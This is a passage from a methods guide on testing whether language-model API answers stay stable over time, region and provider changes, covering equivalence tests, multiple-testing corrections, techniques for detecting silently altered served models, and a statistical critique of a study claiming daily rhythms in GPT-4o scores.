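In that study, models judged the same answer for correctness ten times. The ICC was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten judgements carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. In the example where occasions vary by 3 points, the ICC within an occasion is only about 0.004. Even so, 120 answers from one morning carry about as much information as 80 independent ones, and 1,000 carry about as much as 190. The limit for that morning is about 234 independent answers, however many are collected.

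### Why a p-value of 0.18 is not evidence of stability

The test on the 62 and 71 answers found no significant difference, but the data are compatible with a large one, since the 95% confidence interval for the change from morning to evening runs from −4 to +22 percentage points. If the true probabilities were exactly 62% and 71%, a test with 100 answers at each time would detect the difference only about 27% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 430 answers at each time. A non-significant result with 100 answers at each time is therefore weak evidence that time has no effect.

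Showing stability requires an equivalence test. The tester first chooses an equivalence margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice, then assumes that the true difference is at least that large and checks whether the data rule this out. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) describes the standard method, two one-sided tests. With a margin of 5 points, one test has to reject a true difference of −5 points or lower, and the other a true difference of +5 points or higher. If each test uses the 5% level, both reject exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −5 and +5 points.

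In the example, the 90% interval runs from −1.9 to +19.9 points, so the result is inconclusive. The table shows how the results of the two kinds of test can combine.

| Morning answers of A | Evening answers of A | p-value for a difference | 90% interval (points) | Conclusion with a 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 of 100 | 71 of 100 | 0.18 | −1.9 to +19.9 | Inconclusive |
| 1,008 of 1,440 | 1,022 of 1,440 | 0.57 | −1.8 to +3.8 | Equivalent |
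| 7,000 of 10,000 | 7,200 of 10,000 | 0.002 | +0.9 to +3.1 | A real change, but smaller than the margin |
| 893 of 1,440 | 1,022 of 1,440 | Below 0.001 | +6.1 to +11.8 | A change larger than the margin |

### How many answers an equivalence test needs

The number of answers follows from the width of the interval. If A has probability p under both conditions and each condition has n answers, the standard error of the difference is

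SE = √(2p(1 − p) / n)

The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the observed difference. It fits inside a margin δ only if the observed difference is smaller than δ − 1.645 × SE in either direction. When the true difference is zero, the observed difference stays within 1.282 standard errors of zero 80% of the time. For 80% power, the tester therefore needs

δ = (1.645 + 1.282) × SE

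Solving for n gives the formula in Knopov and Shvai:

n = 2p(1 − p) × (1.645 + 1.282)² / δ²

With p = 0.70 and δ = 0.05, n is about 1,440 answers per condition. Halving the margin to 2.5 points would quadruple this to about 5,760. The calculation assumes that the true difference is zero. If it were 2 points, still within the 5-point margin, the tester would need about 2,900 answers per condition.

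With fewer than about 455 answers per condition, this test cannot show equivalence. With 100 answers at each time, even identical counts of 70 and 70 would give an interval from −10.7 to +10.7 points. Knopov and Shvai describe a real case, an earlier study by Knopov that compared two methods of training a model, with two runs each. The average scores differed by less than 0.006, but the study could not show that the methods were equivalent within 0.01. Knopov and Shvai later calculated that two runs per method had only about a 3% chance of showing this, and that 80% power would have required twelve runs per method.

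Their variance formula separates scatter between training runs from scatter between test items, and only more runs reduce the scatter between runs. Similarly, in a study of time, only more days reduce the scatter between days. If occasions vary by 3 points, 1,440 morning and 1,440 evening answers spread over 20 days give a power of about 64%. A power of 80% requires about 2,080 answers at each time of day. The tester can calculate the difference between morning and evening for each day and put a 90% interval around the average of the 20 differences. Lin notes that averaging within groups like this is mathematically equivalent to a more complex multilevel model when the groups are the same size.

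### Choosing the margin

The margin should depend on what the answers are for, and the tester has to fix it before seeing them. A drift of 5 points would not overturn a study whose main finding is a 20-point gap between two models, but a 5-point margin is too wide if the gap is only 3 points. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) justifies its own 5-point margin in a similar way. It used the margin to compare eight models in its top group, which were 30 to 48 points from the next group, so a 5-point difference within the top group would hardly affect anyone's choice of model.

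A tester who did not set a margin in advance can still report which differences the data exclude. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest margin that would contain the 90% interval, as an upper limit on the effect rather than a claim of equivalence. In the morning and evening example, that limit is about 20 points.

### Testing many questions and factors

Testing 30 questions for effects of time, location and earlier requests takes 90 tests. If nothing has changed, tests at the 5% significance level will still produce 4.5 false alarms on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 99%.

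The Holm procedure limits the chance of even one false alarm to 5%. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/90, the next with 0.05/89, and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported effects to 5%. The tester finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k/90, and reports the k smallest as significant.

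Suppose the five smallest of 90 p-values are 0.0002, 0.0005, 0.0008, 0.0015 and 0.004, and the rest are above 0.05. The first two are significant under Holm's method, since the third exceeds 0.05/88 = 0.00057. The first four are significant under the Benjamini–Hochberg method, since the fourth is below 0.05 × 4/90 = 0.0022 and the fifth is above 0.05 × 5/90 = 0.0028.

Lin recommends choosing a small set of main tests in advance, applying Holm's method to those, and treating the rest as exploratory. Here the main tests could cover the average effects of time, location and earlier requests over all 30 questions. Holm's method then compares their p-values, from smallest to largest, with 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. The researcher can apply the Benjamini–Hochberg method to the 90 tests of single questions. Lin also advises disclosing every comparison and any prompts that the researcher tried and abandoned.

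The two one-sided tests in an equivalence test don't need a correction for multiple testing. *Multiple testing* (2026) explains that the true difference cannot be both below −5 points and above +5 points, so at most one of the two tests can give a false result. A tester who claims equivalence only if the tests for time, location and earlier requests all pass doesn't need a correction either. However, three independent tests with 80% power each have only about a 51% chance of all passing, so the tester needs to collect more answers. A tester who picks out whichever of the 30 questions pass and calls those stable does need a correction.

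### Reporting the result

A reader needs to know what the tester compared, how precise the comparison was, and which version of the model it covered. Lin adds that a report should give the number of independent groups, such as days, and the ICC. Here is a model statement with invented figures:

> We tested the snapshot `example-model-2026-05-01` through the provider's European endpoint from 1 to 21 September 2026, at temperature 1 and top_p 1, with no system prompt and all tools off. Each day we sent 30 questions four times at 08:00 UTC and four times at 20:00 UTC, in separate requests and random order. Of 5,040 requests, 12 failed (7 morning, 5 evening), and we did not replace them. The most common pilot answer to each question made up 70.4% of morning answers and 69.8% of evening answers. The difference was −0.6 percentage points, with a 90% interval of −3.3 to +2.1 based on 21 daily differences.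 This interval lies within the ±5-point margin we registered on 20 August. The ICC for answers from the same occasion was 0.004. None of the 30 questions showed a significant difference after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. We conclude that the average for these questions was equivalent at these two times of day during these three weeks. We did not test other times, locations or model versions, and single questions may have shifted by more than 5 points.

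## Finding out whether the served model has changed

If the answers differ by more than chance would explain and the saved requests are identical byte for byte, the provider has probably changed the weights, the hidden prompt or the serving stack. Users cannot inspect any of these, so they have to rely on what the provider discloses, when and where the difference appears, and tests designed to detect a change behind an API.

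### What names and fingerprints guarantee

An alias guarantees nothing, and even Anthropic's promise about snapshots does not cover the software around the weights.

Some APIs also return a backend fingerprint, a short code for the configuration of the servers that produced the answer. OpenAI introduced `system_fingerprint` in 2023 with its seed setting, so that users could tell when a backend change might explain why the same seed produced different text. Not every model or interface returns a fingerprint. A new fingerprint shows that the provider changed its configuration, but not what it changed or whether the answers are different. An unchanged fingerprint is weaker evidence that nothing changed, because the provider decides which changes produce a new code. Saving the fingerprint with every answer is still useful. If two codes are in use on the same day and the answers differ between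 them, the date cannot be the cause.

GPT-5.6 Sol is a recent example of a reported change under an unchanged name. The model was released on 9 July 2026, according to *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's developer account announced on X on 29 July that the company had altered the model since its release. The paper's requests used `gpt-5.6-sol`, an undated name that could not have revealed the change. The paper describes the alteration only as enhancements to refine performance, which could mean new weights, a new hidden prompt or different serving software. This description does not establish that the change reached the API as well as ChatGPT.

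Cummins-Mburu and colleagues suggest that the change may have made the model worse within days. Their July scores are poor evidence for this, because the trial ended on 28 July, the day before the announcement, and the model did best on 26 July.

A provider can also change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. In three incidents in 2025, xAI's model Grok ran on the X platform with a modified system prompt. According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, two of the incidents were attributed to rogue employees and the third to a bad update.

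### Anthropic's faults of August and September 2025

In August 2025, many users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had got worse. The company later traced the complaints to three faults in its serving stack. The table draws on Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, InfoQ (2025) and The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. A TPU is a chip that Google designs for machine learning, and a compiler translates a program into instructions for a chip.

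| Fault | Effect on answers | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| The router sent requests to servers set up for a coming one-million-token context window | Weaker answers | Sonnet 4 from 5 August: about 0.8% at first, and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August |
| A wrong setting on TPU servers caused errors in token generation | Odd characters and broken code | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 from 25 to 28 August, and Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September |
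| A compiler bug disrupted the step that finds the most probable tokens | Lower-quality output chosen too often | Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks |

The routing error affected few requests at first, but a change to load balancing on 29 August sent more requests to the wrong servers. Some users then got many bad answers while others got none. Kellogg's commentary on the report, *Anthropic full postmortem* (2025), explains that the routing was "sticky", so a session that had reached a wrong server kept returning to it.

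Sticky routing could badly mislead a tester. Suppose the correct servers answer A with probability 0.70 and the wrong ones with probability 0.50. If a share w of requests goes to the wrong servers, the overall probability of A is

(1 − w) × 0.70 + w × 0.50

With w at 0.8%, this is 69.8%, and even at 16% it is 66.8%. An average over many users would hardly show the fault. But a tester whose requests all went to a wrong server would measure 50%, and a colleague in another city whose requests all went to correct servers would measure 70%. They might conclude that location had changed the answers, when the difference came from the servers they reached.

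Kellogg also presumes that the long-context servers ran a differently trained version of the model. If so, a router error gave some users answers from different weights, which makes the distinction between a changed model and a changed serving stack less clear.

Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's denial of a common suspicion: "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." If accurate, this rules out a deliberate policy but not accidental effects of load. Batch size still changes the rounding, and a load-balancing change had just spread one of the faults. The Decoder reports that Anthropic admitted the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long, so a provider's silence is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

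### Comparing samples of text

Model Equality Testing, a method from Gao and colleagues, needs only the text of the answers. The tester collects one set of answers from the API and another from a reference, which can be the same API at an earlier date or a trusted copy of an open-weight model. The test checks whether answers from different sets are less alike than answers from the same set.

It scores the similarity of two texts with a string kernel, a rule that turns a pair of texts into a number. The Hamming kernel counts the positions at which both texts have the same token. The distance between the two sets is their Maximum Mean Discrepancy (MMD):

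MMD = (average similarity within the reference set) + (average similarity within the API set) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets)

Suppose the reference answers are "the cat sat" and "the cat slept", and the API answers are "a cat sat" and "a dog sat". The two reference answers match each other at two word positions, and so do the two API answers. Comparing each reference answer with each API answer gives 2, 1, 1 and 0 matches, an average of 1. The MMD is therefore 2 + 2 − 2 × 1 = 2. If both sets came from the same distribution, the MMD would be zero on average, and a permutation test shows how far from zero it could be by chance.

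In simulations, Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 passages from Wikipedia and collected an average of ten answers per passage. Their test had a median power of 77.4% across several kinds of change, including quantisation and watermarking. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

They then tested 31 endpoints from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. An endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those of both the full-precision weights and a 16-bit copy. Eleven failed, including every endpoint from Perplexity. On the Wikipedia passages, the answers from Perplexity's Llama-3 8B differed from the original model's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did.

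A model can fail the test even if its weights are unchanged. Perplexity's answers were less varied than the reference answers, which a lower temperature or another decoding setting could also cause. Another of the companies, Fireworks, disclosed that it used semantic caching, which reuses stored answers and so changes their distribution even if the model is intact. A model with altered weights may also pass. All of Together AI's endpoints passed, although the company disclosed that it used quantisation. Percy Liang, one of the paper's three authors, co-founded Together AI, and the paper declares this interest.

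Later work found the method less reliable. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it could distinguish smaller models from their 8-bit copies. Its power was always below 20% and usually near 5%, the rate of false alarms. The test did better on larger models, but not when only 20% of the answers came from the 8-bit copy. Gao and colleagues had reported good power against 8-bit copies using the same kind of prompts, and it is unclear why the results differ. A third group later found almost no power against 8-bit copies of two other small models, which supports Cai and colleagues' result.

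One reason for the low power is that quantised copies behave much like the originals. In tests by Cai and colleagues, Llama-3-70B scored 78.17% on the MMLU multiple-choice test, compared with 77.84% for an 8-bit version. A tester who cares about average accuracy may not mind missing such a change, but answers could still shift on questions where the model's top options are almost equally likely.

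Cai and colleagues also found large MMD values between copies of the same model and attributed them to the inference framework, the software that runs the model. At temperature 0, none of 100 answers from various API services exactly matched those from a local copy, for either of two models. A different framework is a real change in the served system, but a tester could easily mistake it for new weights. Asking the model does not reliably show what changed. Models usually named their family and developer correctly, but direct questions about size or quantisation succeeded less than 5% of the time.

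### Tracking logprobs

If the API returns logprobs, reading them takes far fewer requests than sampling tokens, because a logprob gives a token's probability directly, which sampling can only estimate from many draws. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a test that sends the letter "x" and asks for one token of output. Many APIs return the logprobs of the five to twenty most probable tokens with that token.

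Rounding makes these numbers fluctuate, so the test compares averages. The tester sends the prompt several times in each period and averages each token's logprob. If a token is missing from one response's list, the tester fills the gap with the lowest logprob in that response. The test statistic is the average absolute change:

S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are token i's average logprobs before and after, and n is the number of tokens. If three tokens move from −0.5, −1.2 and −3.0 to −0.6, −1.0 and −3.6, then S = (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.3. A permutation test again gives the p-value.

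The researchers compared methods on 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a method gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one, so guessing gives 0.5. Logprob tracking reached 0.915, compared with 0.878 for accuracy on 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for Model Equality Testing. Logprob tracking could often detect a single step of extra training. At GPT-4.1's prices, collecting one response an hour for a year costs $0.14.

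They also monitored 189 real endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of the suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be the most stable. No provider confirmed any of the 37. xAI and Fireworks did not reply to questions about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

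The monitoring was much less sensitive than the laboratory tests. To avoid false alarms, the researchers flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, so they could have missed many smaller changes. Logprobs are natural logarithms, so a change of 1 in a logprob means the probability has risen or fallen by a factor of about 2.7.

Given that limit, the results for OpenAI are fairly reassuring. The monitoring found no change on 19 OpenAI endpoints over a combined 6.9 years of observation, including the snapshot `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` between June and December 2025. If large changes occur independently at a constant rate, seeing none in 6.9 years rules out a rate above 3 / 6.9 ≈ 0.43 per endpoint per year at the 95% level. The average across all providers was 0.86 per endpoint per year. However, endpoints from one company share systems, so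 they are not fully independent.

Logprob tracking can miss some faults. Checking one token of output will not reveal a change that only shortens answers. If the API calculates logprobs before it samples a token, a sampling fault like the one in Haiku 3.5 may leave them unchanged. A fault that affects 16% of requests moves the average by only 16% as much as it would if it affected every request. Access to logprobs is also limited. In a survey of OpenRouter, 164 of 710 reachable endpoints (23%) returned them. Cai and colleagues listed Anthropic among the providers that did not offer them in March 2025.

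### Watching prompts with nearly tied answers

When an API returns only text, border inputs, the prompts with nearly tied first tokens, can partly replace logprobs. The reason they work follows from the two-token formula, where p is the first token's probability, d is its lead in logits and T is the temperature. A small shift in d changes p by p(1 − p)/T times the shift. The variance of a single answer is p(1 − p). The strength of the signal, squared and divided by this variance, is

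p(1 − p) / T²

With an exact tie, p stays at 0.5 at any temperature above 0. Lowering T from 1 to 0.1 then raises the value from 0.25 to 25, so a tester needs about a hundredth as many answers. If one token leads by 1, the same reduction shrinks p(1 − p) so much that the value falls from 0.20 to 0.005. Chauvin and colleagues prove, for any number of tokens, that as the temperature approaches 0, small changes become ever easier to detect on tied prompts and almost impossible to detect on others.

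One method compares new answers to five border inputs with a stored baseline. On altered open-weight models, it reached an AUC of about 0.9, and hourly tests would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The best version of Model Equality Testing reached an AUC of 0.88 and would cost $67 a year.

The researchers then checked 53 commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days. They reported a change only if the distance from the original answers stayed low for at least four days and then high for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this rule. The change at one of them matched a public record. Together AI announced in its changelog for 29 January 2026 that requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 would go to a different model, Ministral-3-14B.

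Eight changes in 53 × 23 endpoint-days is a rate of 2.4 per endpoint per year, almost three times the rate from logprob tracking. The studies covered different endpoints and used different thresholds, and the border-input study selected cheap endpoints, so the higher rate does not show that changes became more common.

The four-day rule filters out brief disturbances, but it also misses any fault that lasts only hours. The method fails if the API hides the first token, as Amazon Bedrock did for two gpt-oss models by withholding their reasoning. Near-ties are far more sensitive than ordinary questions, so a positive result should lead to a test on the study's own questions.

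### Ranking answers with a local copy

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for open-weight models that needs only one API answer per prompt. The tester sends 100 ordinary prompts to the API and uses a local copy of the published weights to generate 100 answers to each prompt.

The local model then scores every answer by how surprising its tokens are. At each position, it ranks all possible tokens from most to least probable. An answer's score is the average logarithm of the ranks of its tokens, so a four-token answer with ranks 1, 1, 3 and 1 scores ln(3)/4 ≈ 0.27. For each prompt, the tester compares the API answer's score with those of the 100 local answers, breaking ties at random. An API answer that scores higher than 80 of them has a rank of 0.80.

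If the API runs the same model in the same way, each rank is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An API with a lower temperature would produce too many ranks near 0, and one that often picks improbable tokens would produce too many near 1. A Cramér–von Mises test measures how far the 100 ranks are from being evenly spread.

The method reliably detected hidden prompts that told a model to ignore its safety rules, and it usually did better than Model Equality Testing against 4-bit copies. Like the MMD test, it had almost no power against 8-bit copies of Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. It also requires running the model locally, which excludes closed models and makes the largest open ones expensive to test.

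A formatting fault can make a served model look like a different model. Hugging Face's API for Mistral-7B left out the space at the start of each answer. This moved every later character by one position, so few characters matched under the Hamming kernel, and the MMD test reported a difference in 100% of trials. The rank-based test reported one in 19%. When Zhu and colleagues put the space back, the MMD test's rate fell to 21%.

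### Choosing a method

The yearly costs in the table assume GPT-4.1's prices and are not exactly comparable. The border-input figure covers a complete test every hour, while the figures for the MMD test and logprob tracking cover one response per prompt every hour, and the tester must accumulate these responses.

| Method | What it needs | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text, and an earlier or trusted set of answers | $146 a year | 8-bit copies of small models, and faults in a minority of requests |
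| Logprob tracking | Logprobs from the API | $0.14 a year | Changes in sampling or answer length |
| Border-input tracking | Text, temperature near 0, and a visible first token | $2.20 a year | Brief faults, and changes that appear only later in an answer |
| Rank-based test | Text, and a local copy of the weights | 100 API answers and 10,000 local ones per test | 8-bit copies of some small models |

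Model Equality Testing is the only usable method for a closed model without logprobs or a temperature setting. It requires reference answers from before the suspected change, so it is worth collecting a few hundred at the start of any long study.

### Differences between regions and hosts

A regional endpoint may run the same model name on different hardware or software. InfoQ quotes Anthropic as saying that it deploys Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia GPUs and Google's TPUs. A fault in the TPU compiler affects only requests that run on TPUs, which may come disproportionately from certain regions. A provider may also update one region before another, in which case their answers would differ for a few days until the second region received the update.

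Different chips alone may have little effect on the distribution of answers. When Zhu and colleagues ran three small models on two types of Nvidia GPU with the same software, the rank-based test detected a difference in 6% to 9% of trials, not far above the 5% expected by chance. For two commercial hosts of one of these models, Llama-3.2-3B, it detected a difference in more than 96% of trials. So if two regions differ by several percentage points, the cause is more likely to be a different version, template, decoding setting or level of quantisation than a different type of GPU. The experiment did not include TPUs or Trainium chips.

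The same model can also change at one host and not at another. In the hourly monitoring, OpenAI's `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` showed no change, but an endpoint called `gpt-4o` on Microsoft's Azure showed one. The Azure name has no date, so it may be an alias that was switched to a different version of the model. Resellers can send successive requests to different hosts, so a tester who uses a reseller should fix the host in the request and save the host's name with each answer.

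### A procedure for finding the cause

The order of these steps matters, because chance and mistakes in the tester's own code are cheaper to check than the provider's systems.

1. Repeat the comparison with new answers. If nothing has changed, two independent tests at the 5% level both find a difference in the same direction only about 0.1% of the time. To compare regions, the tester can simply sample both again. Nobody can collect new answers from last March, but a tester who stored answers to extra questions then can ask those questions again now. If the difference disappears, chance is the likely explanation, although a brief fault may also have ended. A large shift confined to certain hours or one account in the original data would point to a fault.

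2. Rule out a changed request. The tester compares the hashes, input token counts and settings, and checks the model name returned with each answer. If the hashes differ, the tester sends the old saved request again. Should the old distribution return, the request caused the difference. If only the token count differs, the cause is probably on the provider's side. The tester should also rescore all the stored answers with one version of the scoring program.

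3. Run the same schedule on a local open-weight model. This control works even when the study concerns a closed model. The tester keeps the weights, software, hardware and prompt date fixed and sends the local model the same questions at the same times. If its answers shift on the same day as the API's, the fault is probably in the tester's code or scoring, since nobody changed the local weights. If only the API's answers shift, the tester's own program is a less likely cause.

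4. Find out when the change began and whether it lasted. A sudden shift that persists for weeks suggests a new version or configuration. A shift that comes and goes suggests routing or load. One that starts at midnight UTC may come from a date in the hidden prompt. The tester can compare the timing with fingerprints, changelogs and the provider's status page, but a missing announcement proves little.

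5. Find out who is affected. The tester sends the same request from several accounts to several regions and hosts within the same hour. A change that affects every region and host at once fits new weights or a new hidden prompt. A change in one region fits a local serving fault or an update that has not yet reached the others. If some sessions give 70% A and others 50%, while each session stays consistent, sticky routing is a good candidate.

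6. Test the endpoint with logprobs, if the API returns them, or with border inputs. Either test can confirm a change on prompts unrelated to the study, provided that the tester recorded a baseline beforehand. Neither can tell new weights from a new serving stack. If logprobs stay within their usual range while the sampled answers shift, the tester should suspect the sampling settings, or a fault that affects only longer requests.

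7. For a closed model, look for signs that only one explanation would produce. With search off, a model that reliably answers questions about events after its old knowledge cutoff probably has new weights, unless the provider put the facts in the prompt. Stray characters in another script or broken code on one platform point to a serving fault. Often neither sign appears. The tester can then ask the provider, but should otherwise report that the served system changed and leave the cause open.

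8. For an open-weight model, try to reproduce both sets of answers locally. Suppose the API answered A 70% of the time in March and 60% in June. If the published weights give 70%, the API probably moved away from the original model after March. If they give 60%, the March endpoint was probably the faulty one, and the provider has since corrected it. The tester then changes one thing at a time in the local copy: the date in the template, the temperature, the framework and the number of bits per weight. If a 4-bit copy gives 60%, quantisation is a possible cause, but many other changes could produce the same figure on one question. The explanation becomes convincing only if the 4-bit copy also reproduces the shifts on the other questions and no other variant does so equally well.

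## What studies of answers over time have found

Several studies have put the same questions to language models on different days and reported that the answers changed. This is evidence against stability only if the researchers kept the model version and the request fixed and the answers varied more than random sampling would explain. Most of the studies below fail one of these conditions. The most careful one tested a GPT-4o snapshot for three months and reported a daily and weekly rhythm, but a model with no rhythm could easily have produced the published figures.

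### Studies in which the model may have changed

The best-known study is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?* by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, which first appeared in 2023. According to Cummins-Mburu and colleagues, it found that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June. The March and June models were different versions, so the study shows that a new version can behave differently, but not that either version was unstable. The first edition of the study had tested only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would have got full marks. Critics argued that the model's usual answer had changed, not its skill at mathematics.

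A longer study, *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti, 2026), has a similar problem. It tested how well OpenAI models could predict the band gap of chemical compounds, a property that determines how well a material conducts electricity. The researchers repeated the test over 18 months with the same prompts and compounds. The typical size of a model's errors on any one occasion differed from its average across occasions by at most 9% for GPT-4, 13% for a model the researchers had fine-tuned (trained further on their own data), 19% for GPT-3.5 and 43% for GPT-4o.

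Some of these changes are probably real. The full test set had about 7,700 compounds, and if Venugopal and colleagues used all of them each time, sampling could hardly have changed the typical error by 9%. But their results table lists the models as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, without snapshot dates, so readers cannot tell whether the weights stayed the same. The researchers attribute the 43% deviation to a change OpenAI made to the endpoint on 20 November 2024. They describe a shift of nearly half an electronvolt in one day, but 43% of GPT-4o's average error is about 0.8 electronvolts, so that shift does not seem to account for the whole deviation. They suggest that upstream changes or randomness made the fine-tuned model vary, but do not separate the two.

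### One physics question, asked for three months

Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Evidence for Daily and Weekly Periodic Variability in GPT-4o Performance*, kept many more conditions constant. They sent one question to the snapshot `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` through the API ten times every three hours from 5 August to 31 October 2025, always with the same prompts and a temperature of 1.

The question, from the German Physics Olympiad, is about how long two batteries can power two light bulbs wired in different ways. It has four answer statements, of which only the last is correct. The model could select any number of them and earned a quarter of a point for each one it correctly selected or left out. Selecting only the last statement scores 1, and selecting only the first scores 0.5. In a pilot, the model neither nearly always succeeded nor nearly always failed, which makes the question sensitive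 to change.

Technical problems stopped data collection for about a day in early October, which left 6,930 answers. Their average score was 0.632, with a standard deviation of 0.260.

The first result supports stability. Tschisgale and Wulff fitted a straight line to the scores and found a slope of 0.000165 points a day, which was not significantly different from zero (p = 0.303). Over the whole period, the slope adds up to about 0.014 points, with a standard error of about the same size, so the 90% interval for the total drift extends no further than about 0.04 points in either direction. If any drift was steady, the average scores at the beginning of August and the end of October were therefore equivalent within a margin of 0.05 points.

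### How Fourier analysis looks for a rhythm

Tschisgale and Wulff looked for rhythms in the scores using Fourier analysis, which describes a series of measurements as a sum of waves with different frequencies. A straight line cannot show a rhythm because the rises and falls cancel out. They averaged the ten scores from each time point and filled the gap in October with the overall average, which gave 702 values.

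To measure the strength of a wave with frequency f, the method compares the scores with a cosine and a sine of that frequency:

a = (2/N) × Σ xₜ cos(2πft)

b = (2/N) × Σ xₜ sin(2πft)

Here xₜ is how far the score at time t is above or below the average, and N is the number of values. The products add up to a large a if the scores tend to rise and fall with the cosine, and mostly cancel if the scores are unrelated to the wave. The sine term, b, picks up waves that peak at other times. The wave's amplitude, its height above the average, is √(a² + b²), and its power is proportional to the square of the amplitude.

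Even a series of random numbers has some power at every frequency, because the products never cancel completely. To estimate how much power chance would produce, Tschisgale and Wulff shuffled the 702 values 1,000 times, which destroys any rhythm. They called a frequency significant if its power in the real data was higher than in 95% of the shuffled series.

They also used a refinement called Welch's method, which divides the series into overlapping segments, here of about 22 days, calculates the power at each frequency in each segment, and averages the results. Averaging makes the estimates less noisy, but using shorter segments means fewer frequencies can be distinguished. A segment of 175 values gives 87 frequencies above zero, in equal steps of 0.046 cycles a day.

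Tschisgale and Wulff expected a daily rhythm whose form changes over the week, for example because people use the servers differently at weekends. Multiplying a daily wave by a weekly one gives two waves with frequencies of 1 + 1/7 and 1 − 1/7 cycles a day, or periods of 21 and 28 hours. Under this hypothesis, peaks should therefore appear near 21, 24 and 28 hours, and near 7 days.

They found six significant peaks. The last column of the table shows how far each peak is from the frequency they linked it to, in steps between neighbouring frequencies.

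| Period of the peak | Amplitude (score from 0 to 1) | Predicted period | Distance in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.3 days | 0.0159 | 7 days | 0.1 |
| 5.5 days | 0.0145 | 7 days | 0.9 |
| 30.9 hours | 0.0150 | 28 hours | 1.8 |
| 21.0 hours | 0.0165 | 21 hours | 0 |
| 9.6 hours | 0.0151 | 11.2 hours | 8.1 |
| 8.6 hours | 0.0144 | 8.4 hours | 1.5 |

Tschisgale and Wulff calculated that the six peaks accounted for about 20% of the variance in the averages. Together, the six waves could move the score by 0.139 from its lowest point to its highest, or about 14% of the scale. They concluded that the model's performance follows a daily rhythm that varies over the week.

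### How well the peaks fit the prediction

Only the peaks at 7.3 days and 21.0 hours closely match a predicted rhythm. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that the 5.5-day peak could be a by-product of the 7.3-day peak, because the method spreads each wave over neighbouring frequencies.

They explain the peak at 30.9 hours the same way, but the blurring does not extend that far. With the method's usual settings, a 28-hour wave would have more than 200 times as much power at the nearest frequency (a period of 27.6 hours) as at 30.9 hours.

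Tschisgale and Wulff make an arithmetic error in explaining the 9.6-hour peak. They link it to waves with frequencies of 2 ± 1/7 cycles a day and give the periods as 10.6 and 9.2 hours. The correct periods are 12.9 and 11.2 hours, both far from 9.6.

There was no peak at 24 hours. Tschisgale and Wulff say this is because the daily rhythm was stronger on some days than on others. But a daily wave that changes only in strength, and keeps the same high and low hours, always has at least as much power at 24 hours as at 21. The pattern would have to shift or reverse on some days to produce a peak at 21 hours without one at 24. For example, morning answers might be better than average on Wednesdays and worse on Sundays. Noise could also have hidden a weak peak at 24 hours.

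The full hypothesis is hard to contradict because it allows peaks at any whole number of cycles a day, plus or minus any whole number of cycles a week. These frequencies are about three steps apart, so every frequency the analysis can distinguish is within 1.6 steps of one of them.

### How many peaks chance would produce

Tschisgale and Wulff did not make the calculations that follow, which use only their published figures.

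They tested each of the 87 frequencies at the 5% level without correcting for the number of tests. A model with no rhythm would therefore produce 87 × 0.05 ≈ 4.4 significant peaks on average. If the tests were independent, it would produce six or more about 27% of the time. Neighbouring frequencies overlap, so false peaks tend to occur in pairs, like those at 7.3 and 5.5 days.

The strongest peak, at 21 hours, is not unusual either. In a random series, a given frequency has a little under a 1% chance of having at least as much power as that peak. With 87 frequencies, the chance that at least one does is about 50%.

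The figure of 20% also looks less impressive given how the method selects frequencies. In random data with variance σ², the power at each frequency averages 3σ²/175 under the method's usual settings, and the 5% threshold is about 1.77 times that average. A frequency that just crosses the threshold therefore appears to explain 1.77 × 3/175 ≈ 3% of the variance. The average false peak, which is somewhat higher, appears to explain 3.5%. Six false peaks would together appear to explain about 21%, close to the 20.3% that Tschisgale and Wulff reported.

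This calculation assumes the standard scaling of SciPy, the software library they used. Their figures fit that assumption, since the threshold would then be a power of about 0.00021 and the weakest of the six peaks has a power of 0.000207. The 14% swing has the same weakness as the 20% figure, because it comes from adding up six waves selected for being large.

### Whether the scores varied more than sampling predicts

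A simpler check does not depend on Fourier analysis at all. If the answer distribution never changes, the average of ten answers has a variance equal to the variance of one answer divided by ten:

0.260² / 10 = 0.00676

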